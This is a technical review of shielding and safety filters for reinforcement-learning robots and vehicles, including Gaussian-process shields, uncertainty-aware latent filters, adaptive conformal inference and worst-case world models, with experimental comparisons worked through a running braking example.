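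*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* makes the worst-case calculation more manageable by sampling finitely many plausible dynamics models and requiring the policy to meet the constraints in all of them. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* comes closer to a shield. Its agent explores optimistically but returns to a conservative policy prepared in advance when a pessimistic prediction indicates that it should.

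### A shield that allows for model error

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) extends Bastani's look-ahead shield to dynamics that the agent has to learn. The extended shield still needs a backup policy and an invariant set in which that policy keeps the system safe.

Bastani's shield simulates a single future, whereas this one predicts an ellipsoid of possible states at each step and carries the uncertainty from each step into the next. It accepts the proposed action only if no ellipsoid contains a failure state and the last one lies entirely inside the invariant set.

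Suppose the model predicts that the car will need 10 metres to stop, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. If the shield allows a 0.0001 risk of hitting the wall, it needs a margin of 3.7 standard deviations, so it makes the car brake 11.9 metres from the wall. Once more data have reduced the standard deviation to 0.1 metres, the car can start braking 10.4 metres away.

Because the backup policy is linear, the shield can calculate the ellipsoids with formulas instead of sampling. To be 99% confident that the risk is below 0.0001, sampling would take about 46,000 simulated futures per decision, all without a failure. The formulas are still slow. With 1,000 data points, a 20-step check for the cart and pole took 1.7 seconds, far too long for a car that makes ten decisions a second.

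#### The lower bound on safety

The risk over an episode is at most the sum of the risks accepted at each decision. If the agent accepts a risk of 0.0001 at each of 1,000 decisions, it stays safe with probability at least 90%. For a run with no fixed end, the accepted risk can shrink from step to step so that the total stays below a chosen limit.

The bound holds with probability 1 − δ if the dynamics are smooth, the error bars are calibrated, and the predicted states are close to normally distributed. In the obstacle-avoidance tasks, a statistical test rejected normality at every step from 12 to 20, though the departures may be too small to matter. The proof also doesn't account for risk adding up across steps. Each ellipsoid covers one predicted step, but a recovery succeeds only if every step does, so a 20-step recovery could in principle carry up to 20 times the stated risk.

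As in Bastani's proof, the safety guarantee holds for any learned policy, so the policy can train without the shield on trajectories simulated in the Gaussian process model. Each trajectory ends at the first safety violation, and the policy earns no further reward. Because the shield does not replace the policy's actions during this training, it learns from the results of its own actions, which avoids the aliasing problem that Markgraf and colleagues described. In the real environment, the agent always acts with the shield.

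#### Results

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the method on ten simulated tasks. At the end of training, the shielded agent was safe in every test episode. The table gives the average return and the share of safe episodes for four of the tasks. DMPS, a later version of Bastani's shield, is given the exact dynamics, and PPO-Lag uses a Lagrange multiplier.

| Task | Gaussian-process shield | DMPS | CPO | PPO-Lag |
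|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole at a target speed | 30.7 / 100% | 65.1 / 100% | 152.0 / 98% | 171.0 / 81% |
| Mountain car | 91.3 / 100% | 81.2 / 100% | −30.4 / 99.5% | 73.2 / 88% |
| Obstacle course 2 | 22.9 / 100% | 20.2 / 100% | 15.3 / 94% | 34.2 / 0% |
| Hopper | 1,000 / 100% | 1,000 / 100% | 1,005 / 98% | 624 / 0% |

On Hopper, the shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never acted. The backup policy earned the entire score of 1,000, which is the reward for staying upright for 1,000 steps.

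The method only partly solves the circular problem. The agent starts with a store of random experience, and violations occurred early in training, before the error bars were reliable. The method also needs an invariant set. Goodall and Belardinelli designed the backup policy for Hopper from the simulator's dynamics, which an engineer with an unknown robot wouldn't have. In their tests, the learned policy was still unsafe without the shield at the end of training.

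### Rules that depend on the past

A rule such as "surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver" depends on the agent's history, so a list of failure states can't express it. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) extends recovery-based shielding to such rules by translating each one into an automaton, a machine that tracks progress towards a violation. For the diver rule, the automaton has 31 states and works much like a countdown. Once its state is added to the agent's own state, the rule can be written as a list of failure states to avoid.

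RECREG trains its own backup policy to minimise the probability of ever breaking the rule, counting a late violation as much as an early one. The shield permits an action if handing control to the backup policy afterwards would keep the probability of a violation below the threshold for that step. A rejected action gets a value of zero in the task policy's training, so the task policy stops proposing it.

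If RECREG knows the exact transition probabilities, it keeps to the accepted risk from the first step. If it has to estimate them, the guarantee requires the agent to have tried every action in every state on the order of

(H/ε)² · |S| · log(|A||S|/δ)

times. Here H is the number of steps within which the danger shows up, ε is the error allowed in the estimated risk, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With H = 10, ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05, 100 states and four actions, this is about 900 million visits to each pair, before any constant factor.

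Having to try every state-action pair is a bigger problem than the size of this number, because the pairs include accelerating one metre from the wall. By the time the guarantee applies, the agent has already taken the actions the shield was meant to prevent.

Goodall and Belardinelli report that RECREG almost always met its safety target on a set of small simulated problems, with some misses in the larger ones. These results come from the last 100 episodes of training, so they don't measure how safe the agent was at the start. A version of RECREG with DreamerV3's world model played the Atari game Seaquest under the diver rule. It earned more reward than AMBS and a Lagrangian version of DreamerV3, with a low rate of violations.

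### Starting from a rough model

Engineers often know the dynamics approximately, and a shield can start from that approximate model. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* applies Hamilton–Jacobi reachability to such a model and updates the safety analysis as data arrive. The shield can then restrict the agent less where the initial assumptions were too cautious.

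*Safe Learning in the Real World via Adaptive Shielding with Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Lu, Gosain and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that measures how far the real system departs from the rough model in each region and becomes more conservative where the difference threatens safety. If the car's model assumed 5 m/s² but the car slowed by only 4.5 m/s² on one stretch of road, such a shield would require earlier braking there. The researchers used the shield to train a Turtlebot 2, a small wheeled robot, in the real world with a small amount of human intervention.

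Data collected in advance can replace a rough model. In *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, Reed and Lahijanian (2024) build a shield with proven probabilistic guarantees from a dataset of randomly sampled transitions. They suggest reusing the data that trained the controller. The shield then protects the finished system, but it isn't available while that data is being collected.

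### Treating uncertainty as a failure

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) presents Dyna-SAuR, a method that needs only a failure set and an initial dataset. It learns both the safety filter and the policy. The filter has to keep the agent away from failures and from any state-action pair for which the model's epistemic uncertainty exceeds a threshold.

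Each round of training has three stages:

1. An ensemble of networks learns the dynamics from all the data so far.
2. The filter trains entirely inside this model. It earns 1 for every step that is both safe and certain. On leaving that region, it receives −1/(1 − γ) and the simulation ends.
3. The policy trains with the filter in place and collects new data in the real environment.

The new data enlarge the region where the model's uncertainty is low, so the next filter can allow more actions. For the car, the first filter might block speeds that don't appear in the data, even on an empty road. As the car collects data at slightly higher speeds, that limit can rise.

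If the agent leaves the safe and certain region after k steps, the filter's return is (1 − 2γᵏ)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a value of 0 means the agent can expect to stay inside for at least 69 steps, and a value of 90 means at least 298.

The filter overrules the policy by setting a boundary in the space of possible actions and replacing any forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. For a car that can only accelerate or brake, the boundary is a minimum amount of braking. Training also penalises restrictive boundaries. Without that penalty, the filter still worked, but the policy earned less reward.

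Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on a cart and pole that had to reach a goal near its physical limits, and on Walker, a simulated two-legged robot with 17 state variables. Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than three other methods, and no run on the cart and pole had more than one failure. Its returns matched or exceeded those of the two other safe methods. Infoprop-Dyna, the model-based algorithm that Dyna-SAuR extends, had higher returns on both tasks but has no safety mechanism. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a policy penalised for failures in the same model would have needed the filter.

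Dyna-SAuR has no formal safety guarantee for the real environment. Where the model's estimated uncertainty is low, the filter is only as good as the model's predictions, and an ensemble can make wrong predictions with low uncertainty. The failure counts also exclude any failures during the collection of the initial dataset.

### What each method has to know first

| Method | Needed at the start | Where the agent is still exposed |
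|---|---|---|
| ActSafe (As and colleagues) | A policy that meets the cost limit | The warm-up period, when the model is a neural network |
| Gaussian-process shield (Goodall and Belardinelli) | A backup policy and its invariant set | Early training, before the error bars are calibrated |
| RECREG (Goodall and Belardinelli) | The exact transition probabilities, for safety from the first step | All the visits needed to estimate the probabilities, if they are unknown |
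| Adaptive reachability (Lu and colleagues) | An approximate model | Differences from the model that the robot has not yet met |
| Dyna-SAuR (Eisele and colleagues) | A failure set and an initial dataset | The collection of that dataset, and confident errors in the model |

A safe initial policy and a backup policy are both easy to supply for a car, because it can drive slowly or brake. They are much harder to supply for a walking robot, which can't just stop in mid-stride. An initial dataset requires the least from the engineer, but someone may have to catch the robot during data collection.

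ActSafe shows that an agent can learn safely without a shield if it starts with a safe policy and a calibrated model. However, the agent has to judge a whole policy before each episode, and the proof assumes that a difficult optimisation problem is solved correctly. A shield avoids both difficulties by checking single actions.

The shield's disadvantage is that it doesn't steer the agent toward the data that would justify loosening it. As and colleagues warn that safety filters can lead to "arbitrarily bad exploration". Oh and colleagues prove that a filter doesn't reduce final return, but their proof covers only a perfect filter. If a filter built on a half-learned model blocks the actions that would correct the model, it can stay too restrictive indefinitely. Eisele and colleagues found signs of this on Walker, where the region of certainty grew less than on the cart and pole and returns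 stopped improving. They suggest deliberately sending the agent where new data would improve the model most, as ActSafe does.

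## Does a shield help if it relies on the same wrong model?

A shield that uses the policy's model can repeat the policy's mistakes. On the wet road, the model predicts a braking rate of 5 m/s², but the true rate is 4 m/s². A shield that relies on that model brakes as late as the policy does, so the car hits the wall at the same speed with or without the shield.

Training a second model doesn't necessarily help. Seo and Bajcsy tested shields on a simulated robot arm that had to tilt one block so that another slid off it onto a third. The sliding block's mass, friction and bounciness varied between runs, and the cameras couldn't show them. The policy was trained separately, without the shield's world model. It failed in 54% of runs both without a shield and with an ordinary latent shield. That shield evaluated each action by its average predicted outcome, which can look safe even when some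 of the possible outcomes are failures.

When Seo and Bajcsy held the block's physical properties constant and retrained everything, the same kind of shield reduced failures from 56% to 39%. One likely reason is that more of the remaining failures were the policy's own mistakes, which a shield can correct even with an imperfect model. The objection about shared error applies only to failures the model mispredicts.

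The simplest protection against those is a fixed safety margin. At 10 m/s, an extra 2.5 metres makes up for the wrong braking rate. At 20 m/s, the model's stopping distance is 40 metres and the true one is 50, so the margin has to be 10 metres. If the shield keeps that margin at every speed, a car at 5 m/s has to brake 12.5 metres from the wall, although it needs only about 3. A margin restricts the car less if it grows only where the model is likely to be wrong, but the shield then needs a way to detect errors.

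### Treating unfamiliar situations as failures

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe a simulated car whose world model had no data on entering one of two forbidden areas. When a predicted trajectory entered that area, the model's next prediction put the car somewhere safe. A latent shield trained on such predictions would treat the area as harmless.

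Their shield, UNISafe, treats predictions with high epistemic uncertainty as failures, as Dyna-SAuR does. It trains an ensemble of networks that each predict a normal distribution over the next latent state. It measures disagreement as the entropy (a measure of spread) of the combined predictions minus the average entropy of the individual ones. The result is zero if all the networks predict the same distribution, even a wide one that represents a random outcome. If five networks make equally narrow predictions that don't overlap, the result is ln 5, or about 1.6.

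UNISafe then replaces the function l(z), which is negative for known failures, with

min{l(z), κ(ε − u)},

where u is the disagreement, ε is a threshold and κ sets the scale. It calculates the safety value V from this new function in the usual way. The shield therefore steps in before the robot reaches a state from which it can't avoid unfamiliar territory.

The networks have to evaluate the current state and action together. Checking only whether the predicted state looks familiar works badly, because world models tend to predict familiar states even in unfamiliar situations. In a test where the training data contained no failures, a check of the predicted state alone detected 56% of unsafe states. UNISafe detected 95%, and it classed 93% of safe states as safe.

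Conformal prediction sets the threshold ε from held-out trajectories so that familiar transitions rarely exceed it. This limits false alarms, but not how often a dangerous prediction looks familiar. The exact threshold also matters, since raising it by 0.3 in the same test reduced the share of unsafe states that UNISafe detected from 95% to 43%.

Seo and colleagues also simulated a robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. They compared UNISafe with LatentSafe, their name for Nakamura and colleagues' original latent shield, across 1,000 starting positions.

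| Shield | Safe successes | Failures | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with a cruder measure of disagreement | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe had a third fewer failures than LatentSafe but overrode about five times as many actions. A cruder measure of uncertainty, which doesn't separate missing data from randomness, prevented slightly more failures, but the robot arm left more than a quarter of its tasks unfinished.

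#### When the whole ensemble is wrong

As with the offline uncertainty penalties, disagreement can't reveal an error that all the networks share. Suppose five networks learned about braking from dry roads and predict rates of 4.9, 5.0, 5.0, 5.0 and 5.1 m/s². Their standard deviation is about 0.07 m/s². The true rate on the wet road is 4 m/s², so they are all wrong by about 1 m/s², roughly fourteen times the standard deviation. Adding more networks trained on the same data would make the estimate of their average more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to the true rate. Seo and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that predictions for familiar transitions can still be biased.

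Errors in latent models can also become harder to detect as a prediction continues. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the type of world model used in Dreamer on four simulated control tasks. They let the model imagine 50 steps ahead and then ran the same actions in the simulator. When the imagined trajectory began in an unfamiliar state, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the level seen in familiar states, while the error in the predicted body position kept growing.

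Berger and colleagues suggest that the latent model pulls imagined trajectories back towards parts of the latent space with plenty of training data, where the networks agree. When a model worked directly with physical measurements, its predictions became unstable and its uncertainty stayed high, so the problem was easy to notice. The latent model also overestimated rewards, perhaps because the trained policy did well in the familiar regions. Berger and colleagues suspect that better uncertainty estimates alone won't solve this, and that the latent model itself has to change.

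UNISafe is partly protected because its value function retains the worst moment of a trajectory, including an early peak in disagreement. But errors also grew in trajectories that began in familiar states and had no such peak.

*The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* reports a similar problem in simulated driving. The world model lost information about obstacles when predicting the future, and ensemble disagreement didn't reveal the loss. Disagreement scored 0.52 at detecting obstacles, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

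### Comparing predictions with what happens

A robot can check each prediction when the next image arrives. That image isn't in the training data, so it can expose an error that every network in an ensemble shares.

Adaptive conformal inference, introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), turns a stream of observed errors into an error margin. It starts with a target miss rate α, the share of errors that may exceed the margin. It also keeps a working rate αₜ, which it updates after every prediction:

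αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, and λ is the step size. The next margin covers a share 1 − αₜ₊₁ of past errors. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, every miss lowers the working rate by 0.04, which widens the margin, and every hit raises it by 0.01. These changes balance when one prediction in five is a miss. Starting from 0.2, five misses in a row bring the working rate to zero and the margin to its maximum.

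The long-run miss rate approaches α even if conditions change. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than that of ordinary conformal prediction, because it holds only on average over the stream of data. For example, a car could be within the margin on an empty road and outside it every time it approaches a wall.

#### Adjusting the shield's threshold

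*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses this method to adjust the threshold of a latent shield called ACoFi. ACoFi estimates an action's safety before it is taken and again after the next image arrives. If the first estimate was too optimistic, the shield becomes stricter. Huriot and colleagues argue that UNISafe can be too conservative because it avoids unfamiliar regions even when they are safe. ACoFi can let the agent enter these regions and adjust to what it observes there.

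In a test of ACoFi, a simulated car had to reach goals among obstacles using only camera images. Out of 1,000 steps, the car spent an average of 287 in states with a negative safety value when it had no shield, 140 with a fixed-threshold shield, and 20 with ACoFi at its strictest setting. The average number of goals reached fell from 5.9 without a shield to 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 0.8 with ACoFi. Most of that loss came from adding a shield, and making it adaptive lowered the average only slightly further.

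However, Huriot and colleagues counted unsafe steps with the same learned value function that the shield uses. If that function is wrong, both the shield and the count are wrong, so these results don't show how many collisions ACoFi prevented. ACoFi's guarantee has the same weakness, because it limits how often the learned value falls below a predicted bound and doesn't limit how often the system actually fails.

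#### Measuring the model's error directly

Cao and Bansal object that ACoFi compares the value function with itself. If a value function learned from a wrong model, its estimates before and after an action can agree and both be wrong. Their shield instead compares the latent state that the model predicted with the one that the encoder computes from the new image. At each step, it does the following:

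1. It measures the distance between the predicted and observed latent states and adds it to a list of past errors.
2. It uses adaptive conformal inference to turn the list into a radius, up to a fixed maximum.
3. It predicts the next latent state under the policy's proposed action and draws a ball of that radius around it.
4. It searches the ball for the state with the lowest safety value.
5. It allows the action if this lowest value is above the threshold. Otherwise, it hands over to the safe policy.

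Suppose the latent state were just the car's distance and speed, and the model predicted 12 metres and 10 m/s, where the safety value is 2 metres. If a difference of 1 metre counts the same as a difference of 1 m/s, the worst safety value within a radius of 0.5 around the prediction is about 0.9 metres. Within a radius of 1, it is about −0.3 metres, so the shield brakes.

The radius is at its maximum at the start of a run, when there are few errors to learn from. Cao and Bansal set this maximum using a separate set of recorded trajectories. If it is too small, the ball can exclude real dangers, and if it is too large, the search can find latent states that don't correspond to anything physically possible.

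#### What the theorem covers

Cao and Bansal prove that, with probability at least 1 − α_cal, the share of steps on which the model's error exceeds the radius is at most

α + α_traj + (max(α, 1 − α) + λ)/(Tλ).

T is the number of steps, and α_cal and α_traj are the tolerances used to set the maximum radius. In the simulated arm experiment, α was 0.2, α_traj was 0.1, λ was 0.05 and α_cal was 0.05. For a run of 100 steps, the bound is 0.47, so the theorem guarantees only that, in 95% of runs, the true latent state lies outside the ball on at most 47% of the steps. For much longer runs, the bound approaches 0.3.

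The bound covers only the model's error, not the robot's safety. Even when the ball contains the true state, the value function can assign that state the wrong value because it was trained on the wrong model. The theorem also assumes that new trajectories resemble the recorded ones, and the shield's interventions can break that assumption. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method gives no formal guarantee of safety.

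#### A slippery patch

Cao and Bansal first tested their shield on a simulated car that drove onto a slippery patch, where it moved at 1.5 times the speed in its training data. The car hit an obstacle when it used LatentSafe, UNISafe or ACoFi. The predictions of UNISafe's ensemble differed no more inside the patch than outside it, and its uncertainty stayed below the threshold until the collision. ACoFi's error score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the patch. Cao and Bansal's shield uses the distance between predicted and observed latent states, which rose at once, so it took over early enough to steer the car away.

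The patch suits this method because the error appears before the danger, but on the wet road from the running example, feedback would probably come too late. While the car holds its speed, the model predicts its motion correctly and the radius shrinks. The first errors appear when the car brakes about 10 metres from the wall, and by then it needs 12.5 metres to stop. Each prediction is off by only about 0.1 m/s, which lowers the safety value by about 0.2 metres. The stopping distance, however, is wrong by 2.5 metres, because the ball allows for an error in the next state while the value function still assumes the wrong braking rate for every step after that. A brake test farther from the wall would reveal the error in time, but the shield would still need a way to correct the whole stopping distance.

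#### Tests with robot arms

In a second simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. With the model's ordinary errors, Cao and Bansal's shield had the fewest failures and about as many successes as the other methods. Cao and Bansal then made the model worse by changing the length of its time step or giving it old images. Their shield now had the highest success rate. UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often classed the situation as unfamiliar and stalled the arm, leaving many tasks unfinished.

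Cao and Bansal tested four shields on a real robot arm that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed 20 successful and 20 failed attempts with each shield under each of three conditions, for 480 runs in total. Under ordinary conditions, all the shields rescued many of the failed attempts. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe and the new shield still rescued many, but LatentSafe and ACoFi rescued few. When the images were ten steps (two-thirds of a second) old, the new shield rescued twice as many attempts as the best of the others. Old images still look familiar, which may be why UNISafe responded too little.

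Searching for the worst state slowed the new shield to about 40 milliseconds per decision, compared with 17 or 18 for the others, but this was fast enough for an arm that made 15 decisions a second.

### Training for the worst plausible outcome

Seo and Bajcsy's method, LUCID, puts the pessimism into the value function itself. During training, a second network changes the world model's predictions to make failure as likely as possible, while the safe policy learns to avoid failure anyway. The value function becomes

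V(z) = min{l(z), max over a of [min over f of E V(z′)]},

where f ranges over plausible distributions of the next latent state z′. Because V appears on both sides, the worst case applies at every step of the imagined future, and small differences can add up as they do in reality.

If the car's model allows for braking rates from 4 to 6 m/s², a value function trained in this way is always based on the wet-road rate of 4 m/s² and makes the car start braking 12.5 metres from the wall. On a dry road, at 6 m/s², the car would need only 8.3 metres, so this protection makes it brake about 4 metres earlier than necessary.

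The difficult part is deciding which outcomes are plausible. LUCID allows only distributions close to the model's own prediction, and it requires the resulting latent states to resemble those in the training data. Conformal prediction sets both limits. Seo and Bajcsy tested them on a simulated car that sometimes steered opposite to its command. LUCID wrongly classed 4% of safe states as unsafe, and removing the training-data requirement raised this to 38%. In a version where the car could instead drift sideways or along its path, the same change raised the rate from 2% to 76%.

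In the block-sliding task, where an ordinary shield had made no difference, LUCID reduced failures from 54% to 19% and raised successes from 44% to 73%. Taking the worst of ten random predictions reduced failures only to 50%, probably because ten samples rarely include the dangerous outcome. Without the requirement to resemble the training data, the arm never completed the task and still failed in 43% of runs.

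LUCID's gains in safety didn't always lead to more successes. Seo and Bajcsy replayed 100 successful human demonstrations of the same task under 20 different combinations of physical properties. Without a shield, only 10 avoided failure under all 20 combinations, compared with 77 with LUCID. But the share of runs that completed the task rose only from 33% to 34%, so the shield mostly turned failures into unfinished tasks. This is partly a result of the test, since a replayed demonstration can't adapt after the shield interrupts it.

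LUCID protects only against outcomes that the model has learned to predict. If every recorded road was dry, the model would predict a narrow range of braking rates, and even the worst of them would be too optimistic for a wet road. Seo and Bajcsy acknowledge this limit and recommend collecting varied data that include failures and rare outcomes.

### A separate encoder for the shield

All these shields read the latent state, so they can't respond to anything the encoder leaves out. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) distinguishes two ways a latent state can be inadequate. The observations may not show whether a failure is happening now, as when a cooking robot has to judge from a colour image whether a pan is overheating. Or the failure may be obvious once it happens but impossible to predict, as when a robot is about to tip a bottle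 and can't see whether it is full.

Comparing predictions with observations doesn't solve this problem. If the encoder drops an obstacle from the latent state, the predicted and observed states can match perfectly while the robot drives into the obstacle. *Latent Safety Filters* (2026) demonstrates this with 60 encoders for a cart on a track. An estimated safety bound was usable for 29 of the 30 encoders with extra training to predict safety, and for none of the 29 ordinary encoders in the comparison. Prediction error didn't distinguish the two groups. A better guide was how much the true safety could vary among states with the same latent state.

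In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian prove that if an encoder gives two situations the same latent state, any shield that reads only that state and the proposed action makes the same decision in both. If the action is safe in one situation and dangerous in the other, the shield will be wrong in one of them, even with a better classifier or a more careful threshold.

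#### Counting the overlap

Two camera images almost never produce exactly the same latent state, so Mootz, Amani and Akhavian group similar latent states and actions into cells. They define the overlap as the share of safe transitions that lie in a cell with at least one dangerous transition. For example, 100 safe and 10 dangerous transitions might fall into three cells:

| Cell | Safe | Dangerous |
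|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 20 | 9 |

The overlap is 50%, because half of the safe transitions are in cells B and C. A shield that makes one decision per cell must refuse both to stop every dangerous transition, so it also refuses 50 safe ones. If it may accept one dangerous transition in ten, it can allow the transitions in cell B and refuse only 20 safe ones. A better encoder could help without letting a dangerous transition through. If it separated the dangerous transition in B from 28 of the 30 safe ones there, the overlap would fall to 22%.

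Mootz, Amani and Akhavian prove that the overlap is the lowest possible share of safe refusals for a shield that makes one decision per cell and accepts no dangerous transition in the data. A real shield can make finer distinctions within a cell, so the overlap can be used to compare encoders but not to predict how many actions a trained shield will refuse.

#### Three designs in a maze

They compared three designs in a simulated maze, where a planner pushed a ball towards a goal. A block stood in a different place in each episode and was visible only in the camera image. In the first design, the shield read the planner's latent state. In the second, the world model also learned to predict safety. The third gave the shield its own encoder, trained only on whether actions had turned out to be safe. All three designs used the same planner, and the ball braked whenever a shield refused an action.

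Conformal prediction set each shield's threshold so that it would accept about 2% of dangerous actions.

| Shield | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Dangerous actions accepted when the block was the cause | Goals reached | Wall contacts | Block contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| Planner's latent state | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| World model also trained on safety | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% | 0% | 1% |
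| Separate encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% | 6% | 1% |

The shield with a separate encoder blocked about half as many safe actions as the other shields, and with it the planner reached as many goals as without a shield. Training the world model to predict safety made little difference.

The shield that used the planner's latent state had a serious weakness despite meeting its conformal guarantee. It accepted only 1.8% of all dangerous actions, but 15% of those where the block was the danger. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian also made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. This shield never distinguished between the two scenes. With the separate encoder, the shield made the right decision in both scenes for 86% of the pairs.

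The separate encoder led in goals but also had more wall contacts than the other two shields, partly because those shields often stopped the ball altogether, so it couldn't hit a wall. The results come from one maze and one world model. The guarantee covers actions like the random ones in the calibration data, but a planner proposes different actions.

A shield with a separate encoder still relies on the same images as the planner. Its encoder can represent a block that the planner's encoder omits, but it can't detect a block that is out of view or infer friction that no image shows. To cover those cases, the shield would need another sensor, such as one that measures wheel slip.

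### Which kinds of independence are worth the cost?

Training the two models separately gives little independence if both have the same gaps in their data or can't observe the same property. New data would help more, and a robot gets some from every observation. Of the methods above, only feedback from observations can reveal a change that nothing in the training data indicated. It reduces performance little while the model is accurate, because the extra caution fades. But the robot has to notice the error in time to act, so feedback is a poor defence against a danger that can first be observed during an emergency stop.

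A larger margin works before the robot gets any feedback. A fixed margin covers errors from any source up to its size, but it restricts the robot unnecessarily where the model is right. Treating unfamiliar situations as failures limits the extra restriction to places with little data, but it can stall a robot that often meets new situations. Training for the worst case suits conditions that vary in the data but that the robot can't observe, such as friction. The robot then always acts as if those conditions were bad.

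A separate encoder is the exception, because in the maze it made the shield both less conservative and better at detecting the block. It requires another network and data labelled for safety, and it recovers only information that the original encoder discarded. It does not correct errors in the dynamics, so a shield for a car on an unfamiliar road would still need a margin or feedback.

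## What happens in experiments when a shield is added or removed?

The most direct way to test the redundancy argument would be to train a policy to be safe in a learned model, then run it with and without a shield that uses the same model. Most published comparisons also change something else, such as the learning algorithm, the fallback action or what the agent can observe, so each result applies more narrowly.

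### The same knowledge as information or as a shield

An agent can use an accurate model to work out what situation it is in, or a shield can use the model to block dangerous actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) compared these two uses in six small grid worlds where the agent saw only part of its situation. In one, the agent had to cross a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it had started or how far each move would take it.

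Both aids came from the same partial model, which lists the possible outcomes of each action but not their probabilities. A state estimator used this model to list every state the agent might be in. The shield then allowed only actions that left the agent a certain way to avoid failure and eventually reach the goal. For example, if the agent might be in cell 3 or cell 4, and moving right from cell 4 leads to a trap, the shield forbids moving right even if the agent is probably in cell 3.

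The main tests used REINFORCE, a simple model-free algorithm from 1992. Only the shielded agents never failed. The state estimator sped up learning in some of the worlds, but less than the shield did. Agents with the estimator but no shield still took unsafe actions. The estimator shows where an agent might be but not what its next action could lead to, so these agents had to learn that by failing.

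The shield also gave the agents more successful episodes to learn from. In the maze, an agent that moved at random hit a trap after about 12 steps, while a shielded one reached the exit after about 47. The shield helped much less in a world where the agent had to evade a faster robot, because the actions the shield blocked would rarely have led to a collision.

When Carr and colleagues let the agent see the full state, REINFORCE quickly learned the optimal policy in all six worlds without a shield. Much of the shield's benefit to learning therefore came from making up for missing information. This supports the redundancy argument, but the unshielded agent still had to learn from its own failures.

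#### Phasing out the shield

Carr and colleagues also trained agents with a shield for 1,000 episodes and then removed it, either all at once or by gradually lowering the probability of applying it from 1 to 0. The table gives averages over the six worlds, with at most one violation per episode.

| Shield | Violations in 5,000 training episodes | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
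| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

After the shield was suddenly switched off, the agents failed in about 47% of the remaining 4,000 training episodes. The shield had kept them from trying any forbidden action, so they had never learned to avoid those actions. When the shield was removed gradually, an agent occasionally experienced the consequences of a forbidden action while the shield still blocked most of them.

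The shield was nearly redundant by the end of the gradual version, but 27 failures occurred before that point and a few more afterwards. Those failures may be acceptable if a violation is only a nuisance, one of the cases in which Carr and colleagues suggest phasing out an overly cautious shield, but they would not satisfy a hard constraint. These are also early results from small worlds, and the agents did not learn from simulated experience.

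### A robot whose physics changes

In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) test safety training and a shield, separately and together, on simulated robots. The robots' gravity, mass, friction, damping and inertia change from one episode to the next.

The robot estimates the current physics with a function encoder, a set of neural networks that each predict one pattern of motion. The encoder adds these predictions together, weighted by coefficients that it fits to recent experience:

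ŝ′ = b₁g₁(s, a) + b₂g₂(s, a) + … + b_k g_k(s, a).

For a car, g₁ might describe the effect of braking at 1 m/s². Its coefficient b₁ would then be the actual braking rate, which the car could estimate after braking briefly. The policy's input includes these coefficients, so it can adapt without further training.

#### Training the policy to be safer

During training, Kwon and colleagues add α times a safety term to the expected return of each action. The term is

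Q_safe(s, a) = −(expected future cost from actions near a) / (total expected future cost + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Both costs are weighted by how often the policy chooses each action. If actions near full throttle account for 30% of the policy's expected cost, full throttle gets a safety term of about −0.3. The term always lies between −1 and 0, which makes α easier to set than a weight on the raw cost. For a policy that never incurs any cost the term is zero, so it doesn't distort the choice between completely safe policies.

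However, the weighting can favour a dangerous action. Suppose a policy brakes 99% of the time, with an expected future cost of 0.1, and holds its speed 1% of the time, with an expected future cost of 1. Braking accounts for about 91% of the total cost and holding speed 9%, so braking gets the larger penalty even though its expected future cost is one-tenth as high. Kwon and colleagues present the preference for rarely chosen actions as a way to encourage exploration.

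#### How the shield chooses an action

At each step, the shield does the following:

1. It checks the robot's distance from the nearest hazard. If the robot is too far away to reach it in one step, the policy acts freely.
2. Otherwise, it samples several actions from the policy.
3. It predicts the next state for each action with the function encoder.
4. It calculates how far each predicted state is from a violation and subtracts a margin of 2Γ. Adaptive conformal inference sets Γ so that about 2% of prediction errors exceed it. The margin is doubled because the predicted positions of the robot and the hazard can both be wrong.
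5. It picks at random from the highest-scoring actions with a positive score. If there are none, it takes the action with the highest score.

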